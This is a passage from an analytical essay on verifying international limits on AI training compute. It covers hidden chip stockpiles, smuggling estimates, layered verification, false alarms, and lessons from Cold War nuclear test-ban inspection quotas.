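Wasil and colleagues want verification to give warning before a country gains any meaningful unauthorized advantage, so the search for secret sites, like inspections, has a deadline.

The most detailed public scenario of such a project is *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and delay its development until 2040. *AI 2040* presents the agreement as a recommendation but its consequences as predictions.

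One branch of the scenario includes a secret Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them in use for AI research and development, so the project has only 0.5 percent as much compute as legal research does. *Covert AI Projects*, a supplement with the detailed analysis, argues that because compute drives progress, a project with so little of it would take more than ten years to reach superintelligence. It could move faster if it learned better algorithms from legal research, which the agreement makes public. The scenario therefore calls for most legal progress to come from larger amounts of compute, which a secret project couldn't copy.

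They are very confident that no secret project would survive to 2040, partly because they expect new tools such as reliable lie detectors. They are less sure without those tools, but still think the other side would very likely discover a project of this size. These judgments concern a project five times as large as the biggest site Koopmanschap and Barten assessed, so the two analyses don't contradict each other.

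The size of the project matters even if the state divides it among many buildings. Suppose the state used 50 sites with 10,000 chips each, and each site had a 10 percent chance of being discovered. If those chances were independent, the Verifier would have a 99.5 percent chance of finding at least one site. But they might not be, since a disguise that worked at one site could work at all of them.

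The time available for the search matters just as much. If a project had a 1 percent chance of discovery each month, a rate invented for illustration, it would have a 70 percent chance of discovery within ten years. That is encouraging if the danger is a slow project to build superintelligence. But at 40 percent of full speed, 500,000 H100s could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 58 days, enough to break the highest proposed training cap. At the same monthly rate, the chance of discovery in that time would be about 2 percent. Counting two years of construction as well would raise it to only 23 percent.

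*AI 2040* could be right that a secret project would probably fail, and a Verifier enforcing a training cap could still miss the violation. The paper's prediction assumes that the project would need many years to become dangerous. If a single forbidden run could produce a dangerous model, the Verifier would have to find the site while the state was building it, or find the chips before they got there.

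## What about AI chips sold before an agreement begins?

Once an agreement begins, inspectors can follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data center. Nobody did this for chips sold earlier. Many of these lack the security features that some verification schemes need, and no public register lists their locations. A state that did not declare some of them could use them to train a model in secret without buying new hardware.

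Shavit accepts that unmonitored older chips limit what the sampling scheme can guarantee. Together with less efficient training on ordinary chips, they set "an implicit lower bound on the minimum training run size" that inspectors can reliably detect. If 10,000 H100s are missing from the register, inspectors can sample every other chip and still not find a training run that uses only those 10,000.

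### How the studies treat old hardware

Wasil and colleagues call chips sold before an agreement begins "legacy hardware" and suggest, in one sentence, that governments might retrofit them or gradually phase them out. They also list using older chips as a way to evade customs checks, since a chip imported years ago creates no new import record.

Baker and colleagues want the Verifier to check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. They write that existing chips "would be a challenge", though the Verifier could perhaps locate many and identify their owners afterward. They are more optimistic about monitoring existing chips that a state has declared, because engineers can attach sensors and some kinds of network tap to installed hardware.

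Harack and colleagues also try to use chips as they are, relying on either the chips' existing security features or recording devices on the network. Either way, the Verifier has to know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten include a registry of chip locations among Harack and colleagues' measures, but a registry lists only the chips that someone has reported or found.

The most detailed plan is in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. An appendix describes eleven ways to find old chips and bring them under monitoring, from mandatory reporting to undercover operations against smugglers, and sets deadlines for clusters of different sizes.

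### Who owns the existing chips?

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to estimate how many chips could be missing. They write that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million "frontier AI chips" to the company that owns them. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to other owners.

These numbers appear to be H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25 percent of the world's total, and that Chinese companies own just over 5 percent. Both shares are consistent with a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI converts chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Inspectors might have to find more or fewer than 20.2 million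 physical chips, because many new chips are faster than an H100 and many old ones are slower.

Epoch AI's ownership data are also a year old. They end in December 2025 and cover only chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, leaving out smaller makers. The stock has certainly grown since then. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia delivered almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, and Colossus 2 alone now has a capacity equal to about 7 percent of the 2025 total.

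According to Epoch AI, the "other" owners of 3.36 million H100-equivalents include smaller cloud companies, businesses that buy their own chips and national laboratories. One of the cloud companies, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data centers. At one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, that would account for about a quarter of the group's total.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

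That limit holds only if the chips in a hidden cluster have no known owner. A government could instead order a well-known company to leave some of its chips out of the declaration. Five American companies own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, or about 14 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. If the American declaration left out 1 percent of that, China would have to find 143,000 H100-equivalents, even though their owners were publicly known.

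An unknown owner is weak evidence that someone is hiding a chip from a treaty, since outside researchers may not know which company bought it. Smuggling is weak evidence too, since a smuggled chip may be in a commercial data center whose owner would register it in return for an amnesty. A chip is hidden from a treaty only if someone deliberately keeps it off the declaration, and that person may have bought it legally.

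### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Smuggling can leave many chips missing from official records. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That would be about 3 percent of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. The 90 percent interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI made two estimates and blended them. One starts with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted from the legal supply chain. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased it to allow for unnoticed smuggling. The result was 530,000, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

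The other estimate starts from the market for banned chips inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the probable number of vendors in 2024, 38 to 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The result was 700,000, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The two estimates are reassuringly close, although they rely on some of the same cases.

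Much of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI assumes a rate between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, though a note in the same report gives the upper end as 60 percent. If allegations covering 150,000 H100-equivalents are true and represent 80 percent of all smuggling, the total is about 190,000. At 25 percent it is 600,000, and at 10 percent it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI based its median partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble the rate for chip smuggling.

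Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged diversions. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting equipment worth $2.5 billion. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court. Reports on smaller sellers describe orders of 200 or 300 chips, which means many smuggled chips may be scattered among ordinary businesses. The estimate is good evidence that hundreds of thousands of chips can escape export controls, but it doesn't show that any government has gathered them for a secret project.

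### China's own chips

American sales records would not cover the chips China makes for itself. By early 2026, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI, which assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers but does not identify the customers. The ownership figures include these chips in China's total of 1.12 million H100-equivalents but exclude smuggled chips. Adding the median estimate for smuggling brings the total to about 1.8 million.

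A Verifier from the United States could ask Nvidia for the serial numbers of chips it had sold to Chinese buyers. To check Huawei's chips, the Verifier would need production records that Chinese companies keep in China. China would have a similar problem checking Google, whose own TPU chips are equivalent to almost 4 million H100s. Records from TSMC in Taiwan might provide an outside check on chips made there, but not on chips made in Chinese factories.

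### What could the missing chips train?

The table shows how quickly missing chips could reach the proposed caps at 40 percent utilization under the low, middle and high smuggling estimates.

| Missing H100-equivalents | Share of the 2025 stock | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
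| 290,000 | 1.4% | 2.4 hours | 1 day | 100 days |
| 660,000 | 3.3% | 1 hour | 11 hours | 44 days |
| 1.6 million | 7.9% | 26 minutes | 4 hours | 18 days |

These times assume that the chips work together efficiently, which would be harder if they were scattered over many small sites. But the violator could train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. The draft treaty assumes 8-bit training at 50 percent utilization, so in its tables 10,000 H100s need only 1.2 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

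How complete the register must be therefore depends on the cap. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a register could omit 10,000 H100s without much danger, since they would need eight years to reach the cap. Under the draft treaty's cap, about 290 unregistered H100s, or one in 70,000 of the 2025 stock, could complete a forbidden training run in 100 days.

### Checking the first declaration

The draft treaty gives each state 120 days to submit a register of every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The register must list the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and the state must update it at least every 90 days.

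The Verifier can visit the listed sites and count the chips, but this doesn't reveal what the state left out. For that, the Verifier needs an independent estimate of how many chips the country should have:

Missing chips = chips received or made − chips exported − chips destroyed − chips declared

If a country has received or made 2 million chips, exported 100,000 and destroyed 50,000, it should have 1.85 million left. If it declares 1.8 million, 50,000 are missing.

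Comparing a company's chip imports with the chips found at its sites has already exposed a large gap. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Investigators can also compare two countries' customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could explain the difference, but so could customs offices recording the same goods differently.

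Governments could count the chips already sold more accurately than outside researchers can, because a treaty could require companies to hand over their sales records. Epoch AI has to infer most sales from company revenue and analysts' estimates. Under the draft treaty, chip designers and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro would provide several years of sales data, and international inspectors would check samples of the records.

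The records become less reliable after the first sale. A chip company often delivers to a server assembler, which may sell to a distributor, which may sell to someone else. The Verifier would have to follow every sale, and one front company could hide where the chips went. The government under suspicion could also tell companies in its territory to falsify their records.

Honest owners will have gaps in their records too, because before the agreement they had no reason to keep proof that they had scrapped a broken chip. If they had scrapped 2 percent of the 2025 stock (a figure invented for illustration) without keeping proof, about 400,000 H100-equivalents would be undocumented. A cheating state could claim that its hidden chips were among them. The comparison would still put an upper bound on the number of missing chips, but under a low cap that bound would probably be too high to rule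 out a violation.

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. The draft treaty cites the example of North Korea, which reported in its first declaration, in 1992, that it had separated a single small batch of plutonium. Laboratory analysis by the International Atomic Energy Agency indicated several batches over several years. In 1993, after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium production, the agency demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

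The inspectors did discover that the declaration was incomplete, but they couldn't establish how much plutonium was missing. Separating plutonium leaves physical traces that help to date the work, so they could check the official account against samples from declared buildings. A Verifier wouldn't have this kind of evidence for AI chips, because a declared chip contains no trace of undeclared ones. It would have to rely on records, witnesses and searches for the buildings that house the undeclared chips.

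### Moving chips to monitored sites

After finding the chips, inspectors have to keep track of them. The draft treaty requires every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are and receive monitoring equipment. Owners of clusters smaller than 1,000 would have to move their chips to a larger site, but would keep ownership and could use them remotely, much as cloud customers do today.

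The draft treaty would begin with the largest clusters. The table compares its deadline for each cluster size with the time a cluster of that size would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, using the drafters' assumptions about training speed.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Deadline for bringing it under monitoring | Time it would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
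| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | 2 years | 2 years |

If inspectors met every deadline, they would reach each cluster of these sizes before it could complete a forbidden run by itself. A cluster of 100,000 chips has the same Day 1 deadline as one of 10,000, but by the drafters' figures it could finish such a run in about three hours. A state could also combine smaller clusters. Ten groups of 100 chips would together need about 12 days, plus any time lost to slower connections between them, but inspectors would have until Day 100 to find them.

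Most chips could come under monitoring quickly, since a few companies own most of them and keep them in large data centers. The drafters expect intelligence agencies to already know where the largest sites are. But to meet the first deadline, governments would need to be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, training inspectors and preparing places to put the chips, all before the treaty took effect.

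A state that planned to cheat could use the same period to hide chips. The drafters acknowledge that introducing the requirements in stages might give states more opportunities to do this. They also write that consolidation may not provide enough assurance if a government deliberately undermines the search on its own territory. For that case, they rely on intelligence and on challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. The treaty would require both the United States and China to approve each challenge inspection, so either could block a visit to its own territory.

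Consolidation would still make cheating harder for anyone who had not already hidden enough chips. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving registered chips, and inspectors could watch the transfer. If a registered chip disappeared, the Verifier would know its last recorded location and holder, which it would not know for chips that went missing before registration.

### Fitting devices to old chips

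Chips in monitored sites may still lack the features to report their own activity. External devices can help track it, and some, like the current sensor in Kimpson's experiment, need no changes to the chip.

Other equipment would be harder to add. The most informative network taps require redesigning the connections between chips. Baker and colleagues write that precise monitoring may require a sensor or tap for every AI chip. Fewer would be enough only if the Verifier accepted larger errors.

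Governments could try to use a firmware update to make old chips report their location. The draft treaty suggests bundling it with security updates that owners want anyway. The drafters concede that owners could decline the update and that current chips' security would probably not withstand an attack by a state. They consider the method useful mainly against private violators.

A more secure retrofit would take an estimated three to seven years, during which inspectors would have to keep the chips under physical supervision. The drafters use estimates by Onni Aarne and colleagues, who expected that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip mechanisms able to resist a covert attack by a capable state. The drafters think that adding these mechanisms to existing chips could take another one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips.

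None of these methods for dealing with insecure chips helps account for missing ones. A government that hides 10,000 H100s will not install the Verifier's sensors or firmware on them. Retrofitting could make a declared data center much easier to monitor, but it would not change Shavit's lower bound.

### Buying chips back or replacing them

Some owners might hand over their chips for money. The draft treaty proposes that governments buy chips outright or offer benefits such as cheap electricity to owners who move their chips to a monitored site. Governments would also buy broken chips at a lower price and destroy them so that nobody could repair them.

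Buying 660,000 H100s would cost about $20 billion at Baker and colleagues' price of $30,000 each. Sellers of smuggled chips might want more, since Epoch AI notes that resale prices can be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. That would raise the total to between $30 billion and $40 billion. A large government that believes the treaty is vital to its security could afford this.

Buy-backs should work best on businesses and dealers, who own chips to make money. The drafters rate buy-backs as very useful to a government collecting small clusters from its own citizens, but only somewhat useful to foreign inspectors. A government hiding chips for a secret training run already values them above their market price.

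Replacing old chips with secure ones would cost far more than retrofitting them. At the same price, replacing all 20.2 million H100-equivalents would cost about $600 billion, although newer chips provide more computing power for the money. Factories would first need a secure design, and the Verifier would have to confirm that each old chip was destroyed, or the program would add to the world's stock of chips. Like retrofitting, replacement would cover only the chips that owners bring in.

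### Waiting for old chips to lose importance

Shavit suggests that the problem may shrink by itself, because older chips matter less as newer ones get faster. This has been happening quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the H100 had fallen below 10 percent of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the newer B300 brought in the majority. A hidden stock of 660,000 H100s would be 3.3 percent of the world's 2025 total. If the total grew to 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, as *AI 2040* assumes, the stock's share would fall to 0.3 percent.

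If the treaty is meant to stop any state from secretly overtaking the leading developers, a hidden stock of chips becomes less dangerous as legal computing power grows. That growth doesn't help enforce a fixed training cap, because 660,000 H100s can still reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 44 days.

The hidden chips will eventually wear out, but probably not soon enough to prevent a violation. If 10 percent failed each year, a rate invented for illustration, about 390,000 of the original 660,000 would still work after five years, and they could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 74 days. The state could also leave its chips switched off until it needed them, or repair broken ones with parts from others. To guard against repairs, the draft treaty counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, but inspectors can't apply this rule to chips they don't know about.

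Hidden chips would have to fail very quickly to offset better algorithms. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the models a hidden stock can train become less capable only if more than two-thirds of its chips fail each year. The next table shows this break-even rate for several speeds of algorithmic progress. It also shows how many H100s it would take, using today's methods, to train a model as capable as 660,000 hidden H100s could train after three years if 10 percent failed annually.

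| Yearly fall in compute needed | Yearly failures needed to cancel it out | What the hidden stock is worth after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (research restricted) | 33% | 1.6 million H100s |
| 3× | 67% | 13 million H100s |
| 6× | 83% | 104 million H100s |

Even at the slowest rate, which assumes the treaty restricts AI research, the hidden stock of chips would more than double in value. So as chips fail, Shavit's lower bound might drop slightly in FLOP, while the models a state could train below it became more capable.

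Old chips become less important as legal computing power grows, but the draft treaty could also slow or stop that growth. It would halt production at any AI chip factory that inspectors couldn't monitor, and would allow the United States and China to limit total output to replacements and "modest expansion". The hidden chips would then remain a similar share of the world's stock for years. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise treat halting all production as the fallback if tracking new chips fails.

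Baker and colleagues expect violations to become easier as factories make more and better chips, and they doubt that any agreement could indefinitely prevent training runs that use a given amount of compute. They suggest that slowing chip production could delay this, at a high cost. If factories instead kept making secure, registered chips, hidden chips would become a smaller share of the total, but a state that openly left the agreement would have more chips to train with.

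## Do several imperfect checks add up to a reliable one?

Sensors and network taps miss chips that aren't on the register, but an employee might still report those chips or a spy might find them. Baker and colleagues therefore want states to combine six layers of verification, which they call "largely independent", so that one layer may catch a violation that another misses.

Each layer is meant to cover every route to a violation, so that it could verify compliance alone. The sensor layer, for instance, checks declarations by re-executing the declared work, uses tests on separate chips to check that this work was legal, looks for unreported work in power readings, and tracks chips to prevent hidden data centers. The whistleblower layer needs only one method, since an employee could report any of these violations. Baker and colleagues also list 15 weaker methods, such as satellite images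 and financial audits, but count them only as supplements because each is either too narrow to cover a whole route or can clearly be evaded.

### How much six layers could add

Suppose each of the six layers has a 50 percent chance of catching a violation. If they fail independently, like six coin tosses, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 percent, so together they would catch about 98 percent of violations.

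Now suppose that one time in five, something defeats all six layers at once. The layers still catch 98 percent of violations the rest of the time, but the overall figure falls to 0.8 × 98, or about 79 percent, and the chance of a miss rises from 1.6 to 21 percent. Adding more layers with the same weakness would hardly help, because even if they caught every violation the rest of the time, the total couldn't exceed 80 percent.

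Testing the layers one at a time wouldn't reveal this problem. In the second example, each layer catches 40 percent of violations overall. If engineers improved every layer until it caught 50 percent, separate tests would give the same results as in the first example, yet the six together would still catch only about 80 percent. To find a shared weakness, testers would have to attack several layers in the same exercise.

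### What could defeat several layers at once

The table shows some plausible shared causes. The last column assumes that each surviving layer independently catches half of violations, and that rate is invented.

| Shared cause | Layers it could defeat | Layers left | Combined detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chip supplier that helps the cheater | On-chip features, sensors with re-execution | 4 | 94% |
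| A small, loyal staff | Whistleblowers, interviews | 4 | 94% |
| An incomplete chip register | On-chip features, network taps, sensors | 3 | 88% |
| An incomplete register and a small, loyal staff | All except national intelligence | 1 | 50% |
| A government that blocks access | All except national intelligence | 1 | 50% |

A chip supplier could affect more than the on-chip layer because the Verifier may want to re-execute work on the same kind of chip the Prover used. A hidden function built into those chips could falsify both the original log and the rerun. Baker and colleagues suggest having the Prover convert its code to run on hardware the Verifier trusts. The Verifier could also simulate the suspect chip on other computers, but one of their interviewees warned that this takes about 10,000 times as much computing and is practical only at very small scales.

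An incomplete register weakens all three technical layers meant to guard against hidden data centers. Two would rely on chips or servers that block forbidden work, and the third on tracking chips throughout their lives. None of these layers helps with an old chip that nobody has found. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the blocking chips would be "only partly redundant" with the other layers, because someone would first have to find the chip factories and perhaps the older clusters.

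The network-tap layer may also depend on the sensor layer. Baker and colleagues write that taps placed farther from the chips might serve more as a supplement to re-execution than as an independent guarantee.

Conditions that each weaken several checks can also occur together. A state that put 1,000 unregistered chips in an ordinary building would avoid the technical checks and need only a few trusted employees. National intelligence would be the main check left, and it would have fewer people to recruit as sources.

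### The case for independence

Baker and colleagues put methods with similar assumptions and drawbacks in the same layer, so that different layers would tend to have different weaknesses. For example, a flaw in a chip's firmware doesn't stop an engineer from talking to an inspector, and a loyal engineer can't change the reading on a sealed power meter.

They also argue that the layers can strengthen each other. To defeat the on-chip layer, a state would need people to find a flaw in the hardware, tamper with chips or slip an altered design into production, and any of those people might reveal the plan. One interviewee with manufacturing experience said that many people at a chip company would normally know about a change to an existing design, because it requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. Another estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers,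 including graduate students. A Verifier might be able to identify the leading ones and give them a chance to report a violation.

If sabotaging the technical layers required 50 extra people, and each independently had a 1 percent chance of exposing the plan, there would be a 39 percent chance that at least one of them exposed it. The layers together would then be more likely to detect cheating than if they were independent, because defeating one would increase the risk of being caught by another.

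This is a good answer to large-scale tampering at declared sites. It is less convincing for a hidden site that uses old chips, because the state has no monitoring equipment to sabotage there. Baker and colleagues point out that such a site would still need builders, maintenance workers, suppliers and finance staff. But a small site would need only a few such people, and Baker and colleagues concede it is unclear whether rewards and protection for whistleblowers would overcome a major effort to keep staff loyal and limit what each person knows.

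The argument that the layers would fail independently is based on how they would work. Nobody has built all six, so nobody has measured how often they would fail together.

### The least guarded route

Extra checks help only if they cover the route the cheater takes. If the Verifier would catch 95 percent of violations at declared sites but only 40 percent at hidden ones, a state that knew this would use a hidden site, and the overall chance of detection would be 40 percent.

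Baker and colleagues call this an approximation. A state might choose a riskier route because the safest one was much more expensive, or because it didn't know which was safest. If it chose at random between the two in this example, its average chance of getting caught would be 67.5 percent. Keeping some of the checks secret could therefore help the Verifier. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some technical details so that experts can test them, while keeping others confidential. A state would probably know a lot about the equipment in its own data centers but much less about a rival's spies, which might make it more cautious about building a hidden site.

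They also note an exception, when a state commits a small violation on each of several routes. Suppose a cap is 10²⁵ FLOP and every check can catch a violation of that size. The state could hide 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP behind false declarations, the same amount in unreported work at known sites, and the same again at a hidden site. Each part would be too small for the checks to catch, but the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

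Baker and colleagues propose a safety margin, such as halving the threshold each time the framework divides the problem in two. Their framework divides it twice, into four routes, so each check would have to catch violations of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under Shavit's sampling formula, catching violations that small would require about four times as many chip inspections.

Using several routes can also be riskier for the cheater. If each of three parts had an independent 20 percent chance of discovery, the Verifier would have a 49 percent chance of discovering at least one, compared with 40 percent for a single hidden site. But if the same failure hid all three parts, the chance would stay close to 20 percent.

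### More checks, more false alarms

Each added check also gives the Verifier another chance to suspect an innocent party. Koopmanschap and Barten use an upper estimate of 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts. If a Verifier examined that many facilities with a test that wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent ones, it would get 300 false leads. If there were one secret site and the test had a 50 percent chance of flagging it, only about one lead in 600 would be real on average. Also searching a million ordinary buildings would add another 10,000 false leads.

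With several checks, the Verifier must decide how many have to flag a site before it investigates. The next table assumes six independent checks, each with a 50 percent chance of catching the secret site and a 1 percent chance of flagging an innocent one.

| When the Verifier investigates | Chance of catching the secret site | False leads among 30,000 facilities |
|---|---|---|
| One particular check flags the site | 50% | 300 |
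| Any of the six flags it | 98% | 1,760 |
| At least two flag it | 89% | 44 |
| At least three flag it | 66% | Fewer than 1 |

To catch 98 percent of violations, the Verifier must therefore pursue nearly six times as many false leads as with one check. Requiring two checks to agree looks much better, since it removes almost all the false leads and still catches 89 percent of violations.

However, a rule requiring two alarms also depends on the checks being independent. A cryptocurrency mine might set off both a power check and a satellite check, so some innocent sites would produce two alarms for the same reason. If a shared cause had defeated five of the six checks, the rule would never detect the secret site. To find it, the Verifier would have to follow up single alarms from the one check that still worked, even though most would be false.

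People can also raise false alarms. Baker and colleagues warn that financial rewards might tempt employees to invent accusations against their employers. They suggest paying only for accusations that the Verifier can confirm independently, but the Verifier would still have to investigate the false ones.

### What can a state do with an ambiguous finding?

Many leads will neither prove a violation nor be easy to dismiss. A whistleblower may have seen only part of a project, and an odd power reading may have an innocent explanation. Baker and colleagues describe five responses to such leads, from mildest to most severe.

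The Verifier can begin by asking for an explanation. Earlier studies of arms control recommended a permanent commission of experts from both sides to handle such questions and settle misunderstandings promptly. If the answer isn't good enough, the Verifier can focus on the suspicious company or site by inspecting more chips, interviewing more staff or assigning more analysts. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency responds to some unclear findings by recounting all the material at a nuclear facility. A recount is slow and expensive, which gives operators a reason to keep good records.

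The next response is to ask for more intrusive access. A compliance test might normally give only a yes or no, but the Prover could allow it to release a few kilobytes of detail. More people could also examine the declarations, starting with the Prover's own employees, and eventually the Verifier might read the code. Each step makes the answer clearer but exposes more secrets.

In an emergency, the Verifier could demand that the Prover switch off some or all of its declared clusters during the investigation. This would stop any violation at those clusters, at a high economic cost, but it wouldn't stop one at a hidden cluster.

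Finally, other states could impose part of a penalty without waiting for proof, to deter a state from committing a series of violations that are each too ambiguous to prove. If each ambiguous finding carried a tenth of the full penalty, ten findings would add up to the penalty for one proven violation. An honest state would also be penalized for false alarms, so it might not sign unless they were very rare.

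The two sides could agree in advance on when to take each step. Daley similarly suggests that they define a significant breach and its consequences before monitoring starts. Daley also warns that trying to reduce uncertainty can create new problems. More access may expose more secrets, and limiting access to protect them leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance.

### Three inspections or seven?

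The American-Soviet dispute over nuclear test ban inspections was also about ambiguous findings, since each underground disturbance that might have been an explosion was a lead to investigate.

*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes a monitoring network that experts from both sides of the Cold War recommended in 1958. Its designer expected it to identify 90 percent of disturbances equivalent to explosions of at least five kilotons. Inspectors would have to examine the rest, which Soviet experts estimated at 20 a year and American experts at 100. Western delegates wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case and every member to have a veto.

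The argument later narrowed to an annual quota. The figures below come from Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, a White House transcript in *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali, 2001), and *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy, 1963).

| Date | Inspections the United States wanted | Inspections the Soviet Union would accept |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | 12 to 20 | None |
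| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

Better seismology explains part of the American change. At the August 1962 meeting that Naftali transcribes, Kennedy said he understood that new data had led the defense secretary to conclude that six inspections would be enough. In a 1963 discussion recorded in the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the American negotiator, William Foster, said that the quota depended on the number of unidentified events, but he doubted that there was an exact formula and added that political judgments also mattered. His Soviet counterpart replied that the United States had halved its demand, and that this showed the earlier number had no foundation.

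Foster also explained that three inspections a year would give the United States only two for most of the year, because it would have to save the third until almost the end in case something suspicious happened late.

If a country had 20 unidentified events in a year and one was a secret test, inspecting three events at random would give a 15 percent chance of including the test, and inspecting seven would give a 35 percent chance. With 100 unidentified events, the chances would fall to 3 and 7 percent. Reducing the number of unidentified events could therefore help more than negotiating a few extra inspections.

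Inspectors could also do better than choosing at random. Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that an unidentified event would be highly suspicious in a region that rarely had earthquakes. In a 1963 note to Kennedy, *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Wiesner pointed out that about three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in two remote areas with few military secrets, the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka. He proposed accepting the Soviet quota of three inspections for the whole country and adding two that the United States could use only in the Kuriles. He thought this would deter secret tests about as well as five inspections anywhere.

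A Verifier looking for data centers could use the same approach. It could set a separate inspection quota for regions with many cryptocurrency mines, where most alarms would probably be false, and keep its other inspections for places where a large, steady power load was harder to explain. With 300 leads and seven inspections, it could visit only 2 percent of them. If a second check reduced the list to 44, seven inspections would cover 16 percent.

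The two governments never agreed on a quota. According to Richards and Zavales, seismic monitoring had by the late 1960s reached the standard that the United States had wanted, even though nobody had built the network the experts recommended in 1958. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground nuclear tests in the three decades after the talks failed.

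## Is a full ban easier to verify than a cap?

The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving out underground tests. Governments negotiating over AI could also choose a rule that they can verify with the tools they have. "Limits on training" covers at least four kinds of rule, which differ greatly in what the Verifier has to find out.

| Rule | What owners may still do | What the Verifier must establish at a declared site |
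|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Nothing with AI chips | The chips draw no power |
| Approved models only | Run models on an agreed list | All the work comes from those models, and none of it is training |
| Training cap | Run models and train smaller ones | How much training took place, and which runs built on each other |
| Limit on research | Anything, as long as research stays below a set share of compute | What every job was for, and how much compute the owner used in total |

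At a declared site, a full ban is easier to verify than a cap, because the Verifier only has to determine whether any training happened. The advantage is much smaller elsewhere, since hidden chips weaken all four rules.

Evidence that one rule can be verified doesn't necessarily apply to another. Kimpson's current sensor flagged nearly all the hidden training on one chip. A ban requires that kind of detection, but under a cap much of that training might be legal. FlashProve can show that an approved model produced a reply, but it can't measure training. Harack and colleagues found that many of the possible agreements they analyzed are verifiable, which doesn't settle whether a training cap is.

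### Switching the chips off

Power metering could verify a complete shutdown more precisely than a limit that lets chips keep running models. In a shutdown, the Verifier could seal the switches that feed the servers and meter the main supply, without learning anything about the owner's models, code or customers. If the meter could distinguish 100 kilowatts from zero, it would detect anyone running more than about 100 H100s. At a site where 100,000 H100s were running models, power metering could leave 5.9 percent of capacity unexplained even in the best case, equivalent to 5,900 chips.

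A full ban would also make it simpler to inspect suspicious buildings. A working AI cluster would be a violation in itself, so inspectors wouldn't need to find out what it was computing.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty drafted by MIRI researchers in November 2025, caps training, with shutdown as a fallback. States register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a monitored site, where owners can keep running existing models. But if the treaty's technical body decides it can't tell whether some chips are doing forbidden work, the owner must power them off, and inspectors must keep confirming that they stay off.

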